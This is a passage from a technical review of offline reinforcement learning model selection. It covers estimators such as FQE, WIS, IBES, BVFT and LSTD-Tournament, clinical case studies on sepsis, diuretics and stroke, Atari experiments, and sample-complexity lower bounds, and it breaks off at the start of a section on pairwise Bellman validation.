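Shengpu Tang and Jenna Wiens compared these methods for choosing hyperparameters in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states, defined by diabetes status and four vital signs. At each step, a policy could choose any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The return was 1 for survival and −1 for death.

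The researchers simulated 10,000 training episodes and 10,000 validation episodes, choosing treatments at random. They then trained 96 candidate policies with different network sizes, learning rates and training lengths, estimated each policy's value from the validation data, and calculated its true value from the simulator's equations. They repeated the whole experiment ten times.

| Method | Average rank correlation | Extra setting | Main computation |
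|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | Number of rounds | A new series of Q-functions for every candidate |
| WIS | 0.74 | Softening, ε | One behaviour model for all candidates |
| Learned model of the environment | 0.66 | Length of simulated episodes | One model, then simulated episodes for every candidate |
| Weighted doubly robust, with FQE | 0.64 | Both ε and the number of rounds | Everything needed for WIS and FQE, plus Q-values for every logged step |

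FQE ranked the policies best but took more computation than training them. Doubly robust estimation ranked them worse than either of its components did, and the policy it ranked first sometimes scored more than 0.5 below the best one on the scale from −1 to 1. Tang and Wiens suggest limited data, randomness in the environment and errors in the estimated behaviour policy as likely reasons. With any of the four methods, the five top-ranked policies almost always included one close to the best, but identifying it among the five would still require trials on patients.

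The training critic's values and the temporal-difference error both had rank correlations below 0.3, in line with Paine and colleagues' results. Some clinical researchers still use temporal-difference error. For example, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) presents Paine and colleagues' selection workflow but scores its hyperparameter settings by this error.

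WIS estimates were noisy but separated good policies from bad ones fairly well, and computing them for additional candidates takes little computation. Tang and Wiens therefore proposed scoring every candidate with WIS, then running FQE on only the most promising. Running FQE on 24 of the 96 candidates gave regret as low as running it on all of them, or lower. This advantage disappeared with only 500 validation episodes, probably because WIS had become too noisy to identify which policies to discard.

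The random treatments gave the log unusually complete coverage. Tang and Wiens also tried validation data from a nearly optimal behaviour policy, which raised regret slightly, but the candidates in that test had still learned from the random data. A hospital has no log of either kind with such broad coverage, so 0.89 is probably close to the best FQE can do on this task.

### Splitting the data more than once

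Tang and Wiens had plenty of training episodes and just as many validation episodes. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022), considered logs of a few hundred or a few thousand episodes, where the split between training and validation data can determine which hyperparameters are selected.

Good outcomes that reveal a better policy may be rare. Suppose only four of 200 patient records contain one. If a researcher splits the records at random into equal halves, one half will contain none of the four about 12% of the time. An algorithm needs at least one of them in the training half to learn a good policy, and the researcher needs at least one in the validation half to recognise it. If the validation set is only a fifth of the data, it will contain none of the four about 41% of the time.

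Nie and colleagues proved that in some decision problems, selecting from a single split of the data picks an inferior setting with substantial probability, and the loss is proportional to the largest possible value. Selecting by average score over many splits finds the best setting with probability approaching 1 as the number of splits grows.

They call their procedure Split-Select-Retrain:

1. Divide the records at random into training and validation halves, and repeat this K times.
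2. For each split, train a policy under every hyperparameter setting and estimate its value from the validation half.
3. Average each setting's K estimates and choose the setting with the highest average.
4. Train a final policy under that setting on all the records.

The procedure selects a setting, not one of the policies already trained, and that setting is then used to retrain on the full dataset. Retraining matters because small datasets have too few episodes to leave any out of training. In the reported tests, most settings produced better policies from the full data than from half of it.

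Ordinary cross-validation also uses several splits, but it divides the records into separate parts and validates on one part at a time. In five-fold cross-validation, each estimate therefore uses only a fifth of the records. With only one validation record, WIS returns that patient's outcome whatever the candidate policy is. When the records are instead randomly split in half several times, the validation halves may overlap, so adding splits does not make them smaller.

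The researchers tested the procedure on simulated sepsis patients, a simulated tutor that teaches children about volume, and simulated robots. They used WIS for sepsis and tutoring and FQE for the robots. The table gives the true average return of the final policy after each selection method. Higher numbers are better.

| Task and number of episodes | Two-fold cross-validation | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Optimal policy |
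|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, full state visible, 200 | −10.26 | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Sepsis, part of state hidden, 1,000 | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Tutoring, 200 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Robot lifting a can, 200 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Robots transporting an object, 200 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Five random splits gave the best result on every task. The fairest comparison is with five-fold cross-validation, which also trains each setting five times. The gain over it was large for sepsis and for transporting an object, but negligible for lifting a can. Two random splits did not consistently beat two-fold cross-validation. On the second sepsis task, selecting from a single split did worst of all the methods, but the gap narrowed as the number of patients rose to 5,000.

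Averaging over splits makes the selection depend less on chance, but it cannot remove an error that recurs in every split. If FQE overrates the same risky policy each time, that policy's average score will also be too high. Retraining on all the records also leaves none for independently evaluating the final policy, a limitation that Nie and colleagues acknowledge.

### Selection on real hospital records

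In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang, Wiens and colleagues (2025) used Split-Select-Retrain to develop a policy for deciding each day whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. Their data covered 36,570 hospitalizations of patients who needed extra oxygen. They chose hyperparameters using WIS on ten random splits of the 2015 to 2018 records and kept the 2019 records for the final estimate.

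They added two safeguards against unreliable weights. A candidate's effective sample size had to be at least 10% of the validation set, and the policy deferred to clinicians in states where neither choice seemed to affect the outcome much. It deferred in 36 of 60 states and went against the clinicians' majority choice in two.

On the 2019 records, the estimated death rate was 5.7% under the policy and 6.2% under the clinicians. The effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805, far better than in the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues. The 95% interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, so the evidence for any benefit across all patients was borderline.

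The team then removed parts of the procedure and compared each version's worst estimate. With a single split, the estimated death rate was 6.24%, no better than under the clinicians. Without deferral, no candidate reached the required effective sample size. These comparisons support both repeated splitting and deferral, but they rely on WIS estimates, so they do not show how many patients would have lived.

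Deferral makes a policy easier to evaluate by making it more like current practice, but this similarity also limits how much the policy can improve on that practice. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the same trade-off by building policies from the treatments that clinicians choose most often in each state.

Someone also has to choose the minimum effective sample size. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) plotted WIS against effective sample size for candidates trained on 18,377 intensive-care stays. Policies with a tiny effective sample size had estimated survival close to 100%, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size rose. An operator who picked the policy with the highest WIS would therefore be relying on one of the least reliable estimates.

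Sun and Tang instead chose the policy with the highest WIS among those above a cutoff. For one group of policies, they set the cutoff at 40 patients when the data had one-hour steps and at 275 with eight-hour steps, because longer steps mean fewer decisions at which a policy can disagree with the clinicians. The lower cutoff is about 1.5% of the validation stays, whereas Lee and colleagues required 10%. Sun and Tang chose the cutoffs by hand, and they acknowledge that no standard rule exists and that their choices may have biased the results.

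### What simulated patients cannot show

Hospital records show which treatment a patient received but not the probability that the clinician would choose it, so importance sampling needs an estimated behaviour policy. Small errors in the estimated probabilities multiply over successive treatment steps. If each recorded treatment has a true probability of 0.5 but an estimated probability of 0.6, a deterministic policy that matches ten recorded treatments gets a weight of 165 instead of 1,024. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) cancels the error only if it is the same for every patient. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) gives the unknown behaviour policy as one reason for rejecting importance sampling for its heart-device data.

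Unrecorded confounders, which affect both the treatment and the outcome, are harder to deal with. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill in a way that physicians notice but don't write down. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% for these patients and from 10% to 8% for the rest. Physicians treat 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the others. In the records, 36.8% of treated patients die, compared with 14% of untreated ones, even though treatment lowers the risk in both groups. WIS, FQE and doubly robust estimation would all wrongly favour never treating, and using more splits would make them favour it more consistently.

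Recording severity does not fully solve the problem if nearly all the sickest patients receive the same care. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for very sick patients, because the records contained many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost no examples of minimal treatment for such patients. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found the same bias against aggressive treatment. No statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder, so that judgement depends on clinicians who know how their colleagues choose treatments.

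The choice of reward can also make a policy look better than it is. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used records of 44,894 stroke patients to train policies that choose drugs to prevent blood clots. The main reward came from a disability score three months later, which largely reflects how ill a patient was on arrival. The effective sample size was 0.21%, too low for importance sampling, so Rhee used FQE. With a penalty for early deterioration added to the reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). After Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

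Subtracting a prediction that depends only on the patient's initial condition shifts every policy's true value by the same amount, so with an exact estimator this step alone would not change the difference between two fixed policies. The drop suggests that FQE had mistaken some of the effect of severity for an effect of treatment, although the two rewards also differed in other ways. Even the larger figure was only about 6% of a one-point change on the seven-level disability scale. Rhee recommends repeating the evaluation with an adjusted reward, and comparing the result with those of causal methods from outside reinforcement learning, before treating an apparent improvement as a clinical benefit.

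Researchers can also introduce errors when they prepare the log. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 grouped irregular records into regular time steps or otherwise resampled them. In real intensive-care data, grouping often made an insulin adjustment appear to come before the glucose reading that prompted it. Frost and colleagues then trained policies on data from a simulator of diabetes patients and tested them in it. With data grouped into two- or four-hour steps, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. With the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate. Validating on records grouped the same way can't reveal this error, because they contain the same distortion.

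A simulator built from real records does not settle how well rare treatments work. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used example, estimates a treatment's effect in a given state only if clinicians gave it there more than 20 times. By default, it assumes that every rarer treatment works like the average of the well-recorded ones. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) found in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* that, under this assumption, random treatment gives 78.0% survival, almost the same as the clinicians' 78.2%. If the simulator instead treats every rare treatment as fatal, survival falls to 0.8% for random treatment and 41.6% for the clinicians.

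Alif and colleagues use these two rules to calculate a range for each policy. The fatal rule gives the lower limit, and the averaging rule gives the upper limit if rare treatments have no hidden benefit. One policy is certainly better than another only if its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. When at least one of the two policies used rare treatments, 46.3% of comparisons passed this test, but only 6.6% passed without the assumption of no hidden benefit. In a separate set of 19 policies, none could be shown to beat the clinicians, or even random treatment, without that assumption.

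## Atari policies that could not be ranked, and the proof that selection can be hard

Offline selection has also failed outside medicine, on video games with large logs that nobody designed to be difficult. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu and colleagues used FQE to rank policies for two Atari games and found that the estimated rankings were almost unrelated to the true ones. They also proved that, in the worst case, every method of choosing policies offline needs an enormous log. They posted the study in 2023 and published a revision in 2026.

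### Two games, five datasets

The games were Seaquest and Breakout. Liu and colleagues sampled a million transitions from a public record of an online agent's training, drawing from different stages to broaden coverage. They used half of the data to train policies with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and kept the other half for selection. The policies differed in training length and in the strength of conservatism. The paper reports 90 policies, but the grid in its appendix, with three strengths and 20 training lengths, gives 60.

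The researchers then ran FQE on every policy with five different datasets. Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and true performance was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout. Ignoring ties, FQE put about 56% of policy pairs in the right order on Seaquest and 51% on Breakout, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

The plots combine all five datasets. If each coefficient also combines them, it may understate how well FQE ordered the policies within a single dataset, because its estimates may be higher on one dataset than on another. In a separate test that avoids this problem, the researchers split each game's candidates into an early group, with up to 500,000 training steps, and a late group, with 550,000 to a million. They measured regret at 1, scaled so that choosing the best policy in the group scores 0 and choosing the worst scores 1.

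Choosing a policy at random gave an average regret of 0.70 on Seaquest's early group and 0.65 on its late group. On Breakout, the figures were 0.40 and 0.62. FQE did not consistently beat random choice, and its results varied widely between datasets. A random regret of 0.70 means that the average policy was much closer to the worst than to the best, so there was plenty of room to do better.

### Sound selectors and sound evaluators

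The Atari results could mean only that FQE works poorly on these games. The study's theoretical part concerns how much data any selection method needs.

Liu and colleagues call a selector (ε, δ)-*sound* if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(selected policy) ≥ J(best candidate) − ε

The probability is over the random contents of the log. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the selector's regret must be at most 0.1 for at least 95% of the logs that the behaviour policy might produce. An evaluator is (ε, δ)-sound if its estimate of a policy's value is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

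An accurate evaluator can always be used to select a policy. The operator estimates every candidate's value to within ε/2 and picks the policy with the highest estimate. That policy's true value is at most ε/2 below its estimate. Its estimate is at least as high as the best candidate's estimate, which is at most ε/2 below the best candidate's true value. The regret is therefore at most ε.

For all K candidates' estimates to be accurate at once with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that each estimate fails with probability at most δ/K. The data an evaluator needs typically grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so for 90 candidates and δ = 0.05, this stricter limit multiplies the number of episodes by about 2.5.

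Liu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, selecting a policy is no easier than evaluating one, even though an operator can know that one policy is better than another without knowing the value of either.

### Measuring a value with a selector

The proof shows how to estimate a policy's value using only a selector. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the target policy π has an unknown value J(π). The proof first adds one decision to the start of the environment. One action gives a known reward r and ends the episode, and the other gives no reward and leads into the original environment.

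The selector then chooses between two candidate policies. One takes the known reward, so its value is r. The other enters the original environment and follows π, so its value is J(π). A perfect selector's choice shows whether r or J(π) is larger. The comparison requires no new episodes, because the results of the added decision are known in advance and can be added to the log.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, had already used this construction with r fixed at 0.5. They used it to extend a result about the difficulty of evaluating policies to the problem of finding good ones. Liu and colleagues instead vary r and search for the point at which the selector's choice changes. If J(π) is 0.7, a perfect selector gives these results:

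| Known reward r | Selector's choice | Remaining range for J(π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Target policy | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Known reward | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Target policy | 0.625 to 0.75 |

Three choices narrow the range to a width of 1/8, and each further choice halves it.

A sound selector may choose wrongly when r and J(π) differ by no more than its tolerance ε′, so J(π) may lie up to ε′ outside the final range. To evaluate π to within ε, Liu and colleagues set ε′ to 2ε/3 and stop when the range is no wider than ε′. The midpoint of the range then differs from J(π) by at most ε′/2 + ε′ = ε. For ε = 0.1, this takes four choices, each of which may fail with probability at most δ/4.

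Any selector that worked with a small log would therefore give an evaluator that did too, so no such selector can exist where no such evaluator exists. Selection is still easier than evaluation for some sets of candidates. For example, if all the candidates have the same value, any choice is sound, even if that value is very hard to estimate.

### A reward that the log almost never reaches

To turn this into a number of episodes, Liu and colleagues adapt a construction from Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. With A actions, episodes of H steps and more than 2H states, some problems require any sound selector to have at least on the order of

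A^(H−1) / ε²

episodes. For 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this is 4⁹/0.01, or about 26 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The hard environment works like a combination lock. At each step, one action leads onward and all the others lead to a dead end. The only reward comes at the end, and its average is either 0.5 or 0.5 − 2ε. The correct action at each step is the one the behaviour policy takes least often, so with four actions it takes that one at most a quarter of the time. A logged episode therefore gets through nine steps with probability at most 1/4⁹, or one in 262,144. Telling the two averages apart takes on the order of 1/ε² observations of the final reward, which is 100 when ε = 0.1, and collecting those takes about 26 million episodes.

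A live trial of the target policy would need only about 100 episodes, again ignoring constants, because the policy always takes the correct action and reaches the final reward.

Choosing a better behaviour policy in advance would not avoid the problem, because every policy has some environment in which the correct actions are the ones it takes least often. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with active data collection, where earlier results guide later actions and the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially.

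The difficulty also requires both long episodes and many states. In Xiao and colleagues' bound for learning a near-optimal policy, the exponent is either the episode length H or one less than the number of states, whichever is smaller. With 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 105 million episodes if there are many states, but only 6,400 if there are four.

### When selection is feasible

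The theorem shows that no selector can succeed on every problem using only a modest log, but it doesn't show that any particular robot or factory presents a problem like the lock. Many real tasks give rewards along the way, and several sequences of actions may lead to similar results. Candidate policies also tend to resemble the behavior in the log they learned from, whereas the target policy in the lock follows a sequence of actions that the log almost never contains.

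Good benchmark results do not show that ordinary problems are easy. Xiao and colleagues observe that promising offline results almost always come from logs produced by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, and they consider such logs unrealistic.

Coverage is the main condition that makes selection feasible. To measure coverage, Liu and colleagues take each candidate, step, state and action, and divide the probability that the candidate reaches that state and takes that action by the probability that the behaviour policy does. The largest ratio, C, must be reasonably small. If a candidate gives a certain drug in a certain state in 20% of episodes, and the behaviour policy does so in 1%, then C is at least 20. In the lock, C is at least 262,144.

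FQE also needs a critic that can represent the right values, and even that may not be enough. Wang and colleagues studied critics that are linear functions of d features of the state and action. They assumed these critics could represent every policy's values exactly and that the logged data covered the features as evenly as possible. In the worst case, an evaluator still needed on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where H is the number of steps in an episode, because small errors can multiply as they pass from later steps to earlier ones.

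In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for learning good policies. Even when C is small and the set of functions includes the optimal values, the amount of data needed can grow with the number of states.

Stronger conditions remove these barriers. One is *Bellman completeness*, which requires that the critic can represent the expected target in every round of FQE, as well as the final values. Another is a log whose states and actions closely match those of the policy being evaluated.

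Amortila and Krishnamurthy (2026) write in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* that the right definition of coverage "remains unclear" even for linear critics. They propose one based on how the features change from step to step. Their definition reduces to earlier ones under further assumptions such as Bellman completeness.

An operator generally cannot calculate C from the log, because C depends on which states each candidate would visit if it were run. The operator can check how often the logged actions match the ones a candidate prefers, but this does not show whether the candidate would reach states that are not in the log.

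### Selecting by Bellman error

Liu and colleagues also developed identifiable Bellman error selection (IBES), which compares the candidates' critics instead of estimating the policies' values. It chooses the critic with the lowest estimated *Bellman error*, defined here as the average squared gap between Q(s, a) and the expected value of r + max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions. Only the optimal Q-function has a gap of zero in every state. The operator then deploys the policy that takes the action the chosen critic rates highest in each state.

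IBES removes the random variation that distorts squared temporal-difference errors, in three steps:

1. For a fixed critic, calculate the error δ = r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) on every logged transition.
2. Train a second network, g, to predict δ from the state and action.
3. Score the critic by the average of 2gδ − g² over the log.

In the earlier example, an action ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 1, each half the time. If a critic gives that action a value of 0.8, the errors are −0.8 and 0.2, with an average square of 0.34. Their mean is −0.3, so g learns to predict −0.3 and the score is 0.09, the square of the critic's actual mistake. A critic with the correct value of 0.5 scores 0.

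The size of the second network is also a hyperparameter, but an operator can choose it without live trials. Once the critic is fixed, each δ is a constant, so predicting it is ordinary supervised learning. The operator trains networks of several sizes and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out transitions. FQE has no such simple check because its targets depend on its own earlier estimates.

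In tests with sizes from 32 to 256 units, choosing the size this way generally did at least as well as fixing it at 32 or 256. IBES also needed less data than a similar method that predicts r + max Q(s′, a′) itself, probably because a good critic's errors are close to zero everywhere, which makes them easy to predict.

In return, IBES makes stronger demands on the log and the candidates.

| Requirement | FQE | IBES |
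|---|---|---|
| Policies that the log must cover | All candidates | All candidates and an optimal policy |
| What the candidates must include | Nothing in particular | A critic with a low Bellman error |
| How to set its own hyperparameters | No standard offline method | Prediction error on held-out transitions |

The log must cover an optimal policy because a low Bellman error shows only that a critic is consistent where there is data. Such a critic could still miss a better policy that the log does not cover.

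The guarantee for IBES also depends on the best critic among the candidates. With high probability, its regret is at most

2H√(C(ε_sub + ε_est))

ε_est is the error in identifying the critic with the lowest Bellman error, and it shrinks as the log grows. ε_sub is the lowest Bellman error among the candidates, and more selection data cannot reduce it. If H = 10, C = 20, ε_sub = 0.01 and rewards are at most 1, the bound on regret is 8.9 out of a maximum return of 10, even with unlimited data. This guarantees almost nothing, although actual regret may be much lower.

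Liu and colleagues show how IBES can fail to select an optimal policy. Multiplying the optimal Q-function by 100 leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so the policy is still optimal, but its critic has a very large Bellman error. IBES would instead select a critic with small random errors, even if those errors led to worse actions.

### IBES against FQE

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole, and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-part pendulum. They also used versions of both in which an action sometimes repeats at random. For each task, they trained 90 CQL policies and selected among them using logs of up to about 1,000 episodes. One type of log came from running a mixture of all the candidates, and the other also included episodes from a nearly optimal policy that sometimes acted at random.

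With about 1,000 episodes, FQE had low regret when the log covered the candidates well. IBES did better when the log included nearly optimal behaviour, especially on Cartpole, and it often beat FQE on small logs. When FQE failed, it had often greatly overestimated one policy, even though the researchers excluded any policy whose estimate exceeded the maximum possible return by more than 100, a sign that FQE had diverged. When IBES failed, the critic with the lowest Bellman error was often not close to optimal.

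Using FQE to shortlist ten policies and IBES to choose among them worked consistently well. But an operator could only collect the logs used in these tests by running every candidate live. The tests therefore show how well the methods can work when logs have good coverage, but not how often real logs have it.

On Atari, neither IBES nor the combined method consistently beat random choice. For Breakout's early group, IBES tended to choose policies with little training. Their critics had small errors because they gave small values, not because they were accurate. In the extreme case, a critic that outputs zero everywhere has an error only on transitions that bring a reward, which may be rare.

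### Why the 2020 study found the opposite

Paine and colleagues reported rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks for policies trained by behavior cloning or critic-regularized regression. These are Spearman coefficients, which are usually higher than Kendall's, but a Spearman coefficient of 0.9 typically corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.7. The choice of measure therefore explains little of the gap.

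The Atari candidates were probably harder to tell apart than those of Paine and colleagues, who varied the learning rate and network width by large factors. Liu and colleagues compared policies saved 50,000 steps apart in the same training runs, and two of their three strengths of conservatism, 4 and 5, were close together. An estimator might reasonably confuse neighbouring policies, but it should still separate the best from the worst.

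The training algorithm may also matter. Cloning and critic-regularized regression copy logged actions, while a CQL policy takes the action with the highest critic value and so may choose actions outside the log more often. But CQL cannot be the whole explanation, because FQE selected well among CQL policies on the control tasks when coverage was good. The use of images cannot be the whole explanation either, since Paine and colleagues' robot-arm and humanoid policies also relied on cameras.

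The amount of data is a more likely cause. The robot-arm logs contained about 3.2 million transitions per task, while Liu and colleagues had about half a million for selection on each Atari dataset. In tests on five Atari games, Zhang and Jiang found that FQE selected well with a million transitions but much worse with fewer. They chose FQE's network design using the live performance of policies on one of the games, so even the good result was not fully offline.

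More data did not solve the problem when the candidates used different network designs. Zitovsky and colleagues used 12.5 million transitions per dataset from the same public record. They scored the five policies each method ranked highest on a scale from 0% for the worst possible five to 100% for the best possible five. FQE scored 98% on Pong but only 41% on Breakout and 34% on Seaquest. The researchers' Bellman-error method scored 81% on Breakout and 65% on Seaquest, so the logs contained enough information to select better policies than FQE did.

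FQE did badly there mainly because it usually ranked shallow-network policies above better policies with deeper networks. When the researchers fixed the network design and used FQE only to decide when to stop training, it did at least as well as not stopping early. Liu and colleagues' candidates differed only in training length and conservatism, so a preference for shallow networks probably does not explain their result. Ranking the same policies again with 25 times as much data would test whether the size of the log explains it.

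## Tuning the evaluator itself by comparing value functions

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) has its own hyperparameters, as do evaluators that learn a model of the environment and simulate the policy in it. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask about such evaluators, "who tunes their hyperparameters?"

A second evaluator would also need tuning, so several researchers have looked for a test that requires no further fitting. The operator fixes one policy π and runs FQE on it under many settings, producing candidate Q-functions Q₁, …, Qₘ. The test must then identify the candidate closest to π's true Q-function, using transitions held back from the fitting. Learned models can be compared in the same way, because simulating π in a model also yields a Q-function.

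The tests rely on the recursive definition of the Q-function, known as the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, π)]

Here Q(s′, π) is the value of the action that π takes in the next state. On a single logged transition, candidate Qᵢ has the temporal-difference error

δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π)

If Qᵢ is correct, δᵢ averages zero for every state and action. On any single transition, δᵢ is usually nonzero because the next state is partly random.

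### Why squared errors pick the wrong function

The obvious validation score is the average of δᵢ² over the held-back transitions, but it can rank a wrong candidate first, as a small invented example shows. From state x, an episode moves to A or B with equal probability and no reward. Leaving A earns 1, leaving B earns −1, and the episode then ends. There is no discounting, and half the logged transitions start at x. The true values are 0 at x, 1 at A and −1 at B. Another candidate has values of 0 at x, 0.5 at A and −0.5 at B.

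| Transition | Share of the log | Squared error, true values | Squared error, half-size values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to A or B, no reward | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A to the end, reward 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B to the end, reward −1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The half-size values get the lower score because the squared errors also include the variance of the target r + γQᵢ(s′, π), which differs between candidates. The true values have a mean squared Bellman error of 0 and a variance term of 0.5, while the half-size values have 0.125 for each. Halving the values at A and B makes the outcome of leaving x look less random, which lowers the score by more than the mistakes at A and B raise it. With a larger log, the evaluator is more likely to make this wrong choice.

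The operator could solve this with two independent continuations from the same state and action, multiplying their two errors instead of squaring one. At x, the true values give errors of −1 and 1 with equal probability, so the product of two independent errors correctly averages 0. The example log contains many transitions from x that could be paired, but a log of joint positions and velocities almost never contains the same state twice. Researchers call this need for two independent samples the *double-sampling problem*.

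IBES and the related method of Zitovsky and colleagues avoid this problem by training another network to predict the errors. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, object that this requires a separate regression for every candidate, which adds computation and another tuning problem. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead adapt cross-validation to choose and tune estimators, despite a common belief that this cannot be done.

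Even without noise, the Bellman error is an unreliable guide to accuracy. If a candidate is 50 points too high everywhere and γ is 0.99, its Bellman error is only 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5 in each state, because the same mistake appears on both sides of the equation. Zhang and Jiang found that squared temporal-difference error selected policies poorly even on two control tasks with no randomness, where the variance term is zero. Liu, Zhao and colleagues accept that Bellman errors can correlate poorly with the error in a policy's value, but reply that nobody has a clear alternative and that the poor results often come from logs with too little coverage, which would make any method fail.

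### BVFT: averaging within groups

The batch value-function tournament (BVFT) averages out the noise by grouping similar transitions. Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang proposed it as a theoretical algorithm, and Zhang and Jiang turned it into a practical one in 2021. To test Qᵢ against a rival Qⱼ, it works as follows:

1. Round both candidates' values to a chosen resolution.
2. Put two logged state-action pairs in the same group if they have the same rounded value under Qᵢ and also under Qⱼ.
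3. Average the targets r + γQᵢ(s′, π) within each group.
4. Calculate the root mean squared gap between Qᵢ and these averages.

A candidate's score is its largest gap against any other candidate, and the candidate with the lowest score is chosen. In the example, x, A and B form three groups. Under the true values, the targets at x average 0, which matches the value there, and the score is 0. The half-size values are off by 0.5 at A and B, so their score is √0.125, or about 0.35.

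The grouping works because, if either candidate is correct, the true Q-function is nearly constant within each group, so averaging does not mix states whose true values differ much. The maximum number of groups depends only on the resolution. With 20 rounded values per candidate, there are at most 400 groups, however complicated the states are.

But the resolution is itself a hyperparameter. A resolution that is too fine puts every transition in its own group, which turns the score back into the squared temporal-difference error, while one that is too coarse combines states with different values. Both mistakes usually raise the loss, so Zhang and Jiang try a range of resolutions and keep the one with the lowest loss. In their tests on Atari and simple control tasks, this rule did about as well as the best fixed resolution chosen in hindsight.

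The original BVFT is designed to identify the Q-function of an optimal policy. A variant, BVFT-PE, evaluates a given policy by using that policy's next action in the targets. On three simulated robots, choosing FQE's settings with BVFT-PE gave more accurate value estimates than using the best single setting for every policy. Finding that single setting would have required knowing the true values, so this is good evidence that FQE can be tuned with held-out transitions, at least on those logs.

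The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. The number of transitions it requires grows as C²/ε⁴, where C measures how broadly the log covers the environment and ε is the tolerated error. Halving ε takes 16 times as much data. If no candidate is exactly right, the bound also multiplies the best candidate's largest error by (2 + 4√C)/(1 − γ), which is about 2,000 when C is 20 and γ is 0.99.

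### LSTD-Tournament: testing errors against the other candidates

Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid squaring the errors at all. A correct candidate's errors average zero for every state and action, so they still average zero after being multiplied by any function of the state and action. LSTD-Tournament uses the candidates themselves as these test functions:

score(Qᵢ) = maxₖ |average of Qₖ(s, a) × δᵢ|

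Random errors in either direction cancel in the average, so computing the score doesn't require groups, a resolution or a second network. In the example, the true values score 0. The half-size values have errors of −0.5 at A and 0.5 at B. Multiplying these by the true values, 1 and −1, gives −0.5 in both cases. The transitions from x contribute 0, so the average over the whole log is −0.25 and the score is 0.25.

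The name comes from least-squares temporal-difference learning, which looks for the weighted sum of given features that best satisfies the Bellman equation. The tournament uses two candidate value functions as the features and checks whether putting all the weight on one of them satisfies the equation.

The guarantee requires the true Q-function to be among the candidates. It also requires that, when the true function is paired with any other candidate, a 2 × 2 matrix built from their current and next values is invertible and its smallest singular value, σ, is not close to zero. The error bound is proportional to 1/(σ√n), where n is the number of transitions, so halving the bound takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times for BVFT.

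The bound becomes useless when two candidates are nearly proportional, as two FQE fits saved a few steps apart might be, because σ then approaches zero. This happens even though confusing two nearly identical candidates would do little harm. In the example, one candidate is exactly half the other, so σ is zero and the guarantee does not apply, but the method still picks the right one.

For their main experiments, Liu, Zhao and colleagues used a normalised variant. Its test functions are Qᵢ and the differences between Qᵢ and the other candidates, each divided by its standard deviation in the data. They give no guarantee for this variant, and a case constructed by Van der Laan and colleagues shows that it can fail. If a test function varies mainly in rare states that are absent from the validation data, its estimated standard deviation is too small, and dividing by it can exaggerate an accurate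 candidate's errors.

### Pairwise Bellman validation: testing errors against differences

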